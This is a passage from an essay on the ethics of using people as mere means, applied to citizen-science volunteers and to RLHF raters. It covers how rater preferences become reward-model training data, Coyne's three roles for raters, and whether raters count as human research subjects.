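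An honest organiser can also pass the test without having everyone's consent. Kleingeld imagines a careful medical researcher who gets a signature from a volunteer's identical twin, who is tricking them both. The researcher made consent a condition and had every reason to think she had it, so she doesn't use the volunteer merely as a means. But a mistaken belief that someone consents is no excuse if it comes from carelessness or ignoring signs of reluctance. Rules on informed consent in medicine likewise require researchers to explain the study and exclude anyone who doesn't agree. A researcher who skips these steps is not excused if she later finds out that nobody minded.

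Some philosophers suspect that the second clause condemns a bad attitude rather than a bad act. Kleingeld partly accepts this. A man who resuscitates joggers only to become famous does what duty requires, as does a shopkeeper who charges children the normal price because honesty is good for business. She concludes that the rescuer uses the jogger merely as a means to his own glory, and that his action is permissible but his reasoning is not. Using someone merely as a means makes the outward act itself wrong only when the act cannot be done any other way, as with secretly taking a healthy person's organs. So showing that a project fails Kleingeld's test does not by itself show that the project should stop.

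Other cases suggest that actual consent is too strict a requirement. Kerstein describes an emergency doctor who can save an unconscious patient only with an experimental treatment and therefore enrols the patient in a study. Kleingeld replies that the doctor may presume consent to the treatment but not to the study, and that researchers will ordinarily ask later and remove the patient's data if the patient refuses. The encyclopedia's more trivial example is harder to answer. Someone moves so that another person's body keeps the sun out of her eyes. She uses that person without asking, and would have done so in any case, but accusing her of any wrong seems absurd.

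### Seeing people as tools

Parfit takes the word "merely" more literally. He thinks we treat people merely as a means when we regard them as tools to use in whatever way suits us best. He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses the most effective methods, however much pain they cause. The other uses only painless methods, though she knows they work less well. Both use their animals, but only the first treats them merely as a means. The second lets concern for their welfare limit what she does.

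On this view, even fairly wicked people can avoid treating others merely as a means. When Parfit's mother was travelling on a Chinese river in the 1930s, bandits stopped her boat. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Parfit writes that they may have acted wrongly but did not treat her merely as a means. A gangster who buys coffee, however, may see the seller as no different from a vending machine. He would rob the seller if it were worth the trouble, but he pays for the coffee and does nothing wrong in doing so. Parfit concludes that seeing people as mere tools is always wrong, but that whether an act is wrong depends on other things, such as the harm it does.

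Parfit later proposed that treating people merely as a means, or coming close to it, is wrong only if the act is also likely to harm them. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) argues that this principle still counts some right acts as wrong when the person acting is selfish. For example, a selfish person might cause a parent a small harm, with the parent's consent, to spare their child a much greater one. The article proposes asking instead whether an act is compatible with fully appreciating the other person as an end, but concedes that this test is less precise.

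Robert Audi's account also depends on motives. A person treats someone merely as a means if they act towards them only to get something, have no concern for any other aspect of what they are doing, and are disposed not to acquire such a concern. The disposition matters because people often think only of what they want for a moment. A tourist who asks a stranger for directions may be thinking only of the station, yet would help if the stranger fell. According to *Means, Ends, and Persons*, a review of Audi's book published by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he would say that such a person treats the stranger solely, but not merely, as a means.

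These accounts can be too lenient. The encyclopedia describes a borrower who lies to get a loan, but who would never hurt the lender's family and would not have lied if doing so were likely to bankrupt the lender. He has some concern for the lender, so he seems to pass Parfit's test and Audi's, though Kant would say that he uses the lender merely as a means. The seabird organisers could pass in the same way. If they removed photographs of dead birds to spare volunteers distress, and lost useful data by doing so, they would not be treating the volunteers as mere tools on these accounts, even though they would still be hiding the sale.

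### Duties, and doubts about the phrase

The encyclopedia also describes Melissa Fahmy's 2023 account, in which you use someone merely as a means if you violate a duty you owe them by using them. This account easily handles the cases that cause problems for consent accounts. Nobody has a duty to avoid standing in a stranger's shadow, and someone who revives a jogger fulfils a duty instead of breaking one. It also explains why consent matters more in some cases than in others. If you lend me your bicycle, I no longer have a duty to leave it alone, but your agreement may not free me from a duty not to degrade you.

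We have to know our duties before we can apply Fahmy's account, which is a drawback. On this account, the seabird organisers use their volunteers merely as a means if they owe them the truth about the sale. They do seem to owe them that, and Reiheld and Gay, who want volunteers to understand who benefits from their work, would presumably agree. But Fahmy's definition won't help someone who denies that organisers have this duty, because it only gives us a name for the wrong once we have found it.

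Allen Wood, a Kant scholar, thinks that people make "far too much" of the phrase "merely as a means." He argues that nobody can derive particular duties from it, and that everything important in Kant's formula lies in the command to treat humanity as an end. Kleingeld replies that Kant used the phrase to sort his own examples. For Kant, the false borrower uses somebody merely as a means, but a man who refuses to help people in need only fails to promote humanity as an end. This distinction would make no sense if the phrase added nothing. Kant also derives particular duties from the phrase in later works. Her reply shows that Kant meant something by the phrase, but not that we can apply it without first settling other moral questions.

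*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* goes further and denies that any form of consent defines the wrong. In the example of the loan, the German word translated as "agree" is *einstimmen*. The paper cites 20 other passages in which Kant uses this word or a related form, and in most of them it means something closer to "be in harmony". Kant also thought that people could wrongly let others use them as mere means, for example out of servility, which would be impossible if agreement were enough to prevent it. The paper concludes that no formula defines the wrong and that we have to judge what an action means in its setting. Consent can help to explain that judgement but doesn't decide it.

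### Agreeing to unfair terms

More familiar cases give reason to doubt that consent is enough. The encyclopedia describes one from the philosopher Nancy Davis, in which a mother cannot afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will serve him as his personal slave. She understands what he wants and why. He doesn't threaten her, since she will be no worse off if she refuses. If informed, voluntary consent is always enough, he does not use her merely as a means if she accepts, which many people find hard to believe.

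Kleingeld can condemn the rich man because of what he asks for. Owning a slave means claiming the use of someone whether or not she consents, so he violates the second clause as soon as the arrangement begins. But this answer depends on the arrangement being slavery. If the mother could leave at any time and accepted his very harsh terms for the children's sake, the second clause might no longer apply.

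Kleingeld says that people do not genuinely consent when they pay an extortionate price for water, or work in a sweatshop, because they have no other way to meet their basic needs. The seller and the factory owner take advantage of this, and she thinks their victims agree only under duress, though she recognises that there is room for debate.

This answer has a difficulty. A thirsty traveller who meets only one water seller has no alternative, whether the seller charges the normal price or fifty times as much. If having no alternative makes his consent worthless, he doesn't genuinely consent to the sale at the normal price either. If he does genuinely consent to that sale, then the other sale is wrong because of its price.

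It is clearer to treat exploitation as a separate wrong. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when the person understands the bargain, agrees to it and gains from it, as the mother gains good schools for her children and the traveller gains water. On the consent accounts, mere use depends on whether the person had a say. The seabird project's fault is that nobody asked the volunteers about the sale. Unlike the extortionate water seller's terms, the project's may be perfectly fair, since the volunteers enjoy the work and most don't mind the sale.

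### Using what people leave behind

The tests apply only if someone uses a person. The seabird organisers plainly use their volunteers, because they ask them to do something. It is less clear whether someone who has only information that came from people is using those people.

Parfit's definition is broad, since it says that anyone who draws on other people's skills, activities or other characteristics treats them as a means. This would include a town planner who counts the people crossing a bridge each morning. Kerstein's definition is narrower because the user must do something to or with the other person, and it is doubtful whether watching is enough. Kant thought that using part of someone's body was using the person, and Kleingeld argues that a thief who takes someone's bag likewise uses its owner. But the people who cross the bridge don't own the planner's count in the way that someone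 owns a bag.

Under the broad definition and a strict demand for consent, the planner uses the walkers merely as a means, because the planner would have counted them whatever they thought. This is a bad result, and avoiding it requires either denying that the planner uses the walkers or accepting that some uses need no consent.

Asking when the user formed the plan resolves part of the problem. The seabird organisers had already arranged the sale when they asked for help, so they used the volunteers themselves, and not just a file of results, as a means to that sale. Suppose instead that they had no such plan, and that five years later another firm bought the file and sold copies. The volunteers might have a complaint against that firm, which never dealt with them. But to say it used them merely as a means, we would need an argument that people keep some claim over what others do with the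 information they supply.

In some cases, consent clearly has to cover later uses. Kleingeld says that the man who revives joggers for glory may not post a picture of an unconscious woman without her consent. Her view that a patient may withdraw data from a study also assumes that consent covers later uses. But unlike the volunteers' file, which describes birds, the picture and the medical data describe the person.

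### Questions for the evidence

The accounts disagree too much to give a single verdict on every project, but they do show what a critic would have to find out. There are four questions:

1. **Does the organiser use the person?** It is enough that the organiser asks for the person's work in order to achieve the end in question. If someone only obtains the results later, the answer depends on the unsettled question about information.
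2. **Did the person agree to this use for this end?** A general wish to help doesn't answer this, and nor does a survey showing that most people would have agreed. The evidence has to show what people knew about the purpose when they took part.
3. **Would the organiser have stopped without agreement?** Nobody can observe an organiser's reasoning directly, but the project's procedures give some indication. It matters whether the organisers asked before they began, whether people could refuse one use and still take part in another, and what happened to the contributions of those who refused.
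4. **Are the terms fair?** This has to be asked even if everyone agreed. The answer depends on what each side gains, what the person gives up, and whether the organiser offers worse terms because the person has few alternatives.

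## How a rater's judgement becomes training data, and whose judgement it stands for

A rater's preference judgement goes through several steps before it changes a chatbot, and at each step the developer decides how much of the rater's view to keep. Companies rarely publish these decisions. According to Lambert, outsiders normally don't see the instructions given to raters. Two of the most detailed public accounts date from 2022, when OpenAI described how it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic described an early assistant of its own.

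### Hiring, instructing and checking raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a screening test in which applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the applicants' flags and rankings with their own. They also asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

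Anthropic instead looked for raters who wrote well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, invited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to chat with a model. They then picked out the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 per cent of the data and assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that good writers would also judge well, and did not filter raters by how often they agreed with anyone.

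The two companies also gave their raters different instructions. OpenAI's raters had pages of guidance on what makes an answer helpful, truthful and harmless. They had to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they tested the finished model, because the researchers said this was "what we really care about". The training rankings didn't quite express even the researchers' own values, because the researchers had put off some difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful.

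An InstructGPT rater ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a rater could produce dozens of preference judgements in one sitting without making each one separately. Anthropic's raters chose between two answers at each turn of a conversation and marked how strongly they preferred one. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

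Developers often check raters against gold-standard labels. Researchers carefully label a small sample, mix those items into every rater's work and see how well each rater's answers match their own. They may also give the same item to several raters and measure how often the raters agree. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes both kinds of screening as standard.

Bai and colleagues found these methods hard to use because they kept updating the model and each rater was having a different conversation with it. When they asked raters to review one another's choices, those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to tell which answer was better. A low score could therefore reflect harder work rather than poor judgement.

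InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would have produced 50 per cent. Many developers don't report such figures. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major papers on the method in which most methods sections gave no agreement statistics.

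### From comparisons to scores

The reward model gives each answer a number. The number means little by itself, but the gap between two answers' numbers can be turned into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater will prefer A. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half.

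Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 1/1.45, or 0.69. The training software then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if she picks A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if she picks B.

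The software then adjusts the reward model to make the loss smaller. This widens the gap between the scores if the rater chose A and narrows it if the rater chose B. A rater who goes against the prediction has more influence on that adjustment than one who confirms it. In this example, choosing B affects the gap a little over twice as strongly as choosing A does.

Suppose that three raters compare the answers, and two prefer A. A developer who keeps only the majority label records a single win for A and discards the third rater's disagreement. The loss then keeps falling however wide the gap between the answers' scores becomes, just as it would if all three raters had picked A.

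If the developer keeps all three judgements, a very wide gap becomes costly because it makes the third rater's choice look almost impossible. The total loss is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of two thirds. That happens when exp(−(rA − rB)) is one half, which means that the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. (It is a coincidence that this matches the probability in the earlier example.)

The dissent now affects the scores, but no one could recover it from them. The same gap could come from one wavering rater who picks A two times out of three, and it doesn't show who disagreed or why. Often no disagreement is recorded at all. To save money, OpenAI had most of the InstructGPT comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so there was no second rater to disagree.

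Bai and colleagues tested whether the probabilities were accurate. When they trained a reward model only on judgements of helpfulness, raters preferred the higher-scoring answer about as often as the formula predicted. When they trained one on both helpfulness and harmlessness, raters preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more often than predicted. The scores can therefore indicate fairly well how divided a particular group of raters would be.

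### Training the chatbot

In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts and the reward model scores its answers. InstructGPT was trained this way on about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had labelled any answers. The software also subtracts a penalty from the score when the chatbot's answers drift too far from those of the model it started as, because a chatbot trained only to raise its score tends to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

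This step can remove dissent that the reward model preserved. The chatbot gets a higher average score by always giving the higher-scoring kind of answer than by giving it two thirds of the time, and only the penalty for drifting limits this shift. Ouyang and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of 0.02. If we consider only the score and the penalty, the ideal chatbot multiplies its original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(gap/0.02). For a gap of ln 2, the multiplier is 2 to the power of 50, more than a thousand trillion. Real training stops far short of this ideal but pushes in the same direction, so a chatbot may almost always give an answer that a third of its raters disliked.

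Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. They still have to decide whom to ask and what to do when people disagree.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks what a rater's judgement is supposed to contribute, and distinguishes three possible roles. ("RLHF" is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "annotation" is the raters' work.)

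A rater's judgement may stand in for the designers' own. The designers know roughly what they want but have no time to assess thousands of answers, so they hire people to judge the answers as they would. If they think a rater got something wrong, they have no reason to let her judgement stand.

A rater may instead provide evidence about something the designers don't know. This could be a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or the views of a community, such as whether most of its members would find a joke offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore this evidence.

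Lastly, raters may have some authority over how the system behaves because of who they are rather than what they know. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority, but a group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to give weight to its decisions. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

Each role calls for a different process. The table summarises Coyne's recommendations, with the evidence role split in two.

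| Role | Selecting | Instructing | Checking | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | Ask what fits company policy | Gold-standard labels, or agreement between raters | A majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence of facts | People with relevant expertise | Ask what the rater knows to be true | Agreement between raters | A majority label is usually enough |
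| Evidence of community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Ask what most people would think | Neither method | Keep the proportions on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask what the system should be allowed to do | Neither method | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

The advice to avoid both kinds of check makes sense. If raters are there to represent a divided public, they ought to disagree with one another and sometimes with the designers. But following the advice leaves the developer with no obvious way to catch raters who click at random.

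Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose a check that needs no outside standard: asking a rater an equivalent question again to see whether the answer stays the same. But when they dropped the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The inconsistency also leaned in a particular direction, so dropping these raters did more than remove random noise. A developer who filters raters for quality may also be changing whose views prevail.

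### Three examples from 2022

Coyne finds all three roles in research from 2022. He reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, and quotes its researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". He also notes that they "soft" rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

The original paper confirms the figure, but the rule was not strict. Ouyang and colleagues chose among applicants using "soft cutoffs" of 75 per cent agreement on both flagging sensitive text and comparing answers, and six out of seven for the written replies, but they made the final choice subjectively. Researchers might also have met the same standard themselves. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, though on a different task.

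Coyne quotes only one item from a longer list by Ouyang and colleagues, who write that they are aligning the model to the raters' preferences, to their own as researchers, and implicitly to those of the customers whose prompts they trained on. In their guidance for the final tests, they also told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they themselves would rather receive from an assistant, which invites a personal preference. Extension seems the best single description of InstructGPT, but it doesn't cover everything the raters did.

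An experiment in the same paper offers some support for this view. The researchers divided the raters into five groups and trained a reward model on the judgements of four. The model correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for raters whose judgements it had trained on. The raters were therefore fairly interchangeable, as one would expect if they all stood in for the same designers. The screening test may also have made them more alike.

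Coyne interprets Anthropic's project as treating raters' judgements as evidence. Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", and they chose raters for the quality of their conversations rather than for sharing the researchers' opinions. But they discussed difficult cases with raters every day on the messaging service Slack, and Coyne thinks this made the raters' judgements less independent, though perhaps unavoidably. The written guidance reduced that independence further, because it described sample answers as "great" or "terrible" and explained why.

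Other critics thought that Anthropic had guided its raters too little. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues objected that letting crowdworkers decide what "harmless" meant showed a lack of commitment to clear standards and could dilute ethical ones. They evidently expect the developer to set the standard and the raters to apply it, which is close to the extension role.

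Anthropic's results give some reason to trust the raters' combined judgement. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although the researchers had trained it only to predict the raters' choices. Combining many people's judgements seems to have cancelled out some of their individual errors and quirks.

To illustrate authority, Coyne points to *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system used to detect toxic online comments, not to train chatbots. The system learns to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment. The person running it then chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance six men and six women, and the system predicts the jurors' votes. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as a standard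 data set implicitly would, and their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

The system makes it clear that somebody has to choose whose views count, but the authority seems to belong to the moderator rather than the jurors. The jurors never see the comment, because the software only predicts what they would say, and a moderator who dislikes the verdict can pick another jury. A hand-picked jury also fails to meet Coyne's own condition that the group be random or representative.

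### When the public description is wrong

Coyne is especially critical of what he calls misattribution, where a developer publicly misdescribes the role its raters played. For example, a company might announce that a panel of ordinary citizens decided how its chatbot will discuss abortion, without mentioning that it removed the panellists who disagreed with its staff. If the chatbot's answers then cause harm, people will blame the panel for decisions that were mostly the company's.

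He compares this to "agency laundering", a phrase other philosophers use for shifting responsibility onto a technology. He thinks one advantage of openly using raters to extend the designers' judgement is that the company remains responsible.

A company can also cause confusion without meaning to. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks a rater might not know whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or her own. Different raters would then answer different questions, and the developer would combine their answers as if they had all answered the same one. He suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

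### Where a fact can correct the crowd

Gordon and colleagues observe that majority labels have worked very well for classifying images but cause problems in tasks such as judging toxicity. They cite earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score dropped to 0.73 once the researchers properly accounted for the people outside the majority.

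Citizen-science projects outvote people too. If 15 Moon Mappers volunteers view the same square of the Moon's surface and only six circle a particular crater, it won't enter the catalogue. But anyone can check a better photograph of the same ground, which may show that the six were right. Another photograph can also reveal mistakes made by the whole crowd, such as the craters it missed under a high Sun.

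A developer who discards the one dissenting rater's answer about the goldfish poems removes a preference, not an error. Questions about what a community finds offensive are an intermediate case between the craters and the poems. No photograph can settle them, but a larger and more representative survey could show that a small group of raters was untypical of that community.

What a gold-standard label represents depends on whether the question has a factual answer. Coyne regards testing raters against the designers' own answers as a clear sign of extension, but that seems too hasty for factual questions. When Moon Mappers scores volunteers against a square that an expert has marked, the expert's marks are the best available estimate of where the craters are, and a volunteer who spots one the expert missed has improved on them. But a gold-standard label for which poem is better can only record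 what its designer liked, or thought other people would like.

### Paid to agree

A rater in the extension role must set aside her own view and answer as the company would. The company needs her attention and her command of the language, but treats her disagreement as a mistake. This sounds like the complaint that citizen-science projects reduce volunteers to tools, and it may even sound worse, since Moon Mappers volunteers at least report what they themselves see. Coyne discusses how developers should design the process, not whether they wrong the raters, so what follows is an inference from the previous section's accounts of mere use.

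The obvious reply is that employees carry out other people's decisions all the time. A teaching assistant marks essays by the professor's scheme, even if she would have given more credit for style. A court interpreter translates testimony he believes is false. Few people would say that their employers use them merely as a means. Kleingeld's demanding account turns on whether people really consent to serve the employer's end in this way, and whether the employer would have gone ahead without their consent. The assistant knows the scheme is the professor's, and she could have turned the job down. A rater who understands that she is there to apply the company's standards is in the same position.

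The reply seems right, but it depends on raters knowing their role. Suppose a company asks people to choose the answer they prefer, then quietly stops sending work to those whose preferences differ from its own. The raters agreed to give their own opinions, not to imitate the company's, so on Kleingeld's account their consent doesn't cover what the company is doing. The company could easily fix this by telling them what it wants. What raters are actually told is a separate question.

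Employees may also object to an instruction they fully understand. Some of Anthropic's raters had to provoke the model into saying harmful things and then pick the more harmful of two answers. Bai and colleagues warned them that they might see upsetting material, and often invited them to stop and do the ordinary helpfulness task instead. This counts in Anthropic's favour on the test of whether the organiser would have stopped without agreement, because raters could refuse one use and still take part in another.

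The three roles also affect what a rater can complain about if the developer overrules her. If her job was to apply the designers' standards, the developer does her no wrong by correcting her. If she was a source of evidence, the developer may be foolish to ignore her, but that alone doesn't wrong her either. But if the developer promised that she and others like her would have a say, and then discarded the answers it disliked, it has broken a promise. It may therefore be morally safer for a company to ask raters to stand in for its designers than to promise them a say it doesn't mean to give them.

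### Human preferences in 2026

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much of the preference data behind today's leading chatbots still comes from people. OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, lists both synthetic (AI-generated) data and "human-generated text", but these categories are too broad to show how much of the preference data came from people.

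Human feedback "continues to play a central role" in training AI models, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), although developers have moved well beyond using it alone and often train on data that AI models generate from written principles. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise reports that most providers depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that they reveal little about how they do it.

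Developers have a strong reason to use less human judgement, because AI judgement is much cheaper. In 2024, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cited an estimate that AI rankings cost a tenth as much as human ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and an AI-generated one at one or two cents. For $100, a developer could buy 76 human-labelled examples or nearly 10,000 AI-generated ones about helpfulness.

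The researchers trained three small open models on human data and on synthetic data at equal cost. At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. On helpfulness, human data caught up only when the researchers spent $13,000 on it, and even then it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarising text, it never caught up. Splitting the money generally did worse than spending it all on the better source.

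These results show what is possible on a small budget, but they are a weaker guide to what large companies do. The human data came from existing collections, some of them several years old, and the price was an estimate for crowdworkers, not specialists. Another AI model judged which answers were better. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but it may still favour the kind of answer that chatbots learn to give from AI-labelled data. The AI models that supply such labels have often been trained on human preferences themselves, so some human judgement may reach the new chatbot indirectly.

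*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a more selective way to combine the two sources. This method spends a limited budget for human feedback on chosen comparisons and leaves the rest to AI. People whose preferences the AI predicts badly have the most to gain from this, if the developer asks them.

Some tasks need no preference judgement. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code, and the developer can reward the chatbot directly for being right. A program can also build comparisons automatically. In Lambert's example, the chatbot is asked to describe the ocean entirely in lower-case letters, and a few lines of code can check which answer followed the instruction. He says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer.

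Automatic checking should therefore shift human raters' work towards questions of taste and value, where no outside fact can correct them.

AI feedback also replaces some of Coyne's three roles more easily than others. In a method called Constitutional AI, designers write a set of principles and a model applies them to pairs of answers. This does much the same job as hiring people to extend the designers' judgement, and it costs less. A model is a less obvious substitute for a representative sample of the public, because its labels reflect what it has learned about people's views rather than what those people would say if asked.

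## Whether a preference is information from the rater or about the rater

A rater who checks whether a program runs supplies information about the program. A rater who picks the poem she likes better supplies information about the poems and also about herself. The from/about distinction separates information a person supplies about something else from information that describes that person. Under American research law, this distinction determines whether someone who helps with a study is a research subject.

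### The words "about whom"

The Common Rule is a set of federal regulations that protect people in research that a US agency conducts, funds or regulates. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom" a researcher gathers information in one of two ways. The researcher may interact with the person, or intervene in their body or surroundings, and then use, study or analyse what they obtain. Or the researcher may obtain or use private information that identifies the person, such as a medical record.

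Most of this definition is easy to satisfy. Interaction includes any communication, and "use" is broader than study or analysis. A researcher who sends a rater two answers and trains a model on her choice has interacted with her and used the information she gave. Whether she is a human subject depends on whether that information is about her.

If it is, the researcher may have to satisfy an institutional review board, a committee that checks that the risks are reasonable and that subjects give informed consent. Many low-risk studies are exempt from most of the requirements, though they still count as research on human subjects. A survey is exempt, for example, if nobody can trace the answers to individuals, or if disclosing them wouldn't put anyone at risk.

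Much commercial rating falls outside the rule because companies pay for it themselves. Improving a product may not count as "research" either, which the rule defines as investigation aimed at "generalizable knowledge". Pratt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research*, a presentation from the ethics review office of the University of California, San Diego, interprets this phrase broadly. On this view, developing a chatbot that helps only its maker learn French is probably not generalizable, but developing one that helps anybody is, because it applies to a broad population. That seems to confuse a product many people can use with knowledge that holds for many people. Still, the ethical question doesn't depend on who funds the work, so the distinction between information from a rater and information about a rater is worth testing on commercial raters too.

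### Labellers as part of the research team

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, ask when the rule covers people who do paid online tasks for AI researchers. In one experiment, some workers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, while others earned a further 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers compared the two groups to see how the arrangement affected what people wrote. In another study, workers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies and gave their age and gender, and the researchers examined how deception varied with those traits. The workers were clearly subjects in both studies, because the researchers wanted to learn about their behaviour.

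More often, researchers hire people to label training data, for instance by marking the parts of speech in a text. The researchers may hold personal information about these workers, such as payment details, but their findings don't depend on it. Kaushik and colleagues argue that such workers are part of the research team.

They first argue from symmetry that how we classify a task should depend on the task, not on who does it. Researchers often label small data sets themselves. For example, one team hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another team did its own highlighting. If the task was the same, either both the crowdworkers and the researchers were human subjects or neither group was.

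Symmetry doesn't settle whether both are subjects or neither is, so Kaushik and colleagues give three reasons for "neither". First, a researcher who labels her own data doesn't seem to be experimenting on herself. Second, her labels help build a tool for research and are not the evidence the research examines. Third, if giving a researcher useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every scientist who passed a measurement to a colleague would be one, which is absurd.

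This is convincing for parts of speech, and it would work for craters too. But universities have differed on what counts as human-subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College that says interviews about "things, products, or policies" may not be human-subjects research. Loyola University asked whether the researchers would publish the data, and whether they interacted with participants or had access to private information about them. If so, the project counted as human-subjects research, even if the information collected was about something other than the participants.

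### Asking what is correct and asking what someone prefers

Lambert introduces his two goldfish poems under the heading "When Preference Replaces Correctness". The symmetry argument becomes harder to apply once that happens.

Suppose a rater falls ill while checking which of two programs runs, and a researcher takes over. If both are competent, the researcher will give the same answer the rater would have given, and the data will be just as good. But if the question is which poem the rater prefers, the researcher can only report her own preference, which is information about her, not about the rater. The two people are still doing the same task, as the symmetry argument requires. However, a researcher who records her own tastes as evidence of what people like is doing something close to experimenting on herself, so the first reason for calling them both team members no longer holds.

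Opinion surveys work the same way. Pratt classes an anonymous survey of students' political opinions as information about the students, but raises a doubt about a survey of farm workers on their farm's antibiotic policy, which may be about the farm. The Common Rule also has an exemption for "taste and food quality evaluation and consumer acceptance studies". An exemption is only needed for something the rule would otherwise cover, so its drafters evidently thought that a person who gives an opinion on food could be a human subject. Whittier's guidance points the other way, since its example of an interview that may not count is one with students about cafeteria menus.

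A remark such as "I prefer the lentil soup" is about both the soup and the speaker, so it matters how the researcher uses it. The reasons that Kaushik and colleagues give conflict in this case, and they don't settle whether the rater is a team member or a subject. A developer who trains a reward model uses the preference to build a tool and may learn nothing about the rater in particular, which suggests that the rater is a team member. Yet the rule covers information about a person even if the researcher merely uses it, which suggests that the rater is a subject.

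The best way to tell is probably to look at what the developer asked. A rater who applies the company's written standards supplies information about the answers, since another trained person could take her place. If she reports what people in her town would find offensive, she gives evidence about the town, in the role that Coyne describes. The information is mainly about her only when she says what she herself likes. Instructions often mix these questions, so a rater could go from colleague to survey respondent and back within an hour. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's final tests, for example, left borderline cases to the rater's own preference.

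### How the same click can change status

Suppose a rater in Kenya picks the shorter of two answers, and a developer trains a model on her choice. Two years later, a researcher sorts the stored choices by country and reports that Kenyan raters prefer shorter answers than American raters do. The same choice that was used to train the model is now evidence about Kenyan raters.

This can happen to factual judgements too. If someone studies whether older raters catch more mistakes, every check becomes information about the person who made it. When Robbins and colleagues compared professionals' crater counts, they also learned about the experts who did the counting.

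Ghafouri and colleagues did something similar with PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. They tested whether the raters' age, income, race, politics and other traits predicted how inconsistent their scores were, and found that these traits explained almost nothing. The raters didn't have to do anything new, because PluriHarms already contained their personal details. Its makers had presumably planned to study the raters, but a company could do the same analysis with ordinary preference data by linking it to its records of who the raters are.

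Kaushik and colleagues point out that researchers can escape review by splitting a study between two teams. The first team hires workers, trains a model on their labels and publishes the data with an anonymous code for each worker. It may not need a review, because it hasn't analysed anything about the workers. The second team uses the published data to study the workers, and may not need a review either, because it never dealt with them and can't identify them. One group of researchers did use published data this way, training models to recognise which worker had written a text. The teams that collected the data would have needed a review to do this themselves.

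A single team can also split its own work into two plans. Under the first, it collects labels and information about the workers but analyses only the labels. Under the second, it removes the workers' identities and analyses the information about them. The workers experience the same thing as in a single study, but no board checks how the researchers treat them.

To close the first gap, Kaushik and colleagues would extend the definition of a human subject to include people when researchers release information about them, as well as when researchers use, study or analyse it. Closing the second gap would require boards to consider related studies together, which is difficult when researchers think of new questions only after seeing the data. The first proposal would also mean reviewing many ordinary labelling projects, because almost any data set with worker codes could be used to study the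 workers, although Kaushik and colleagues think most labellers are not subjects.

### Whether raters have the preferences they report

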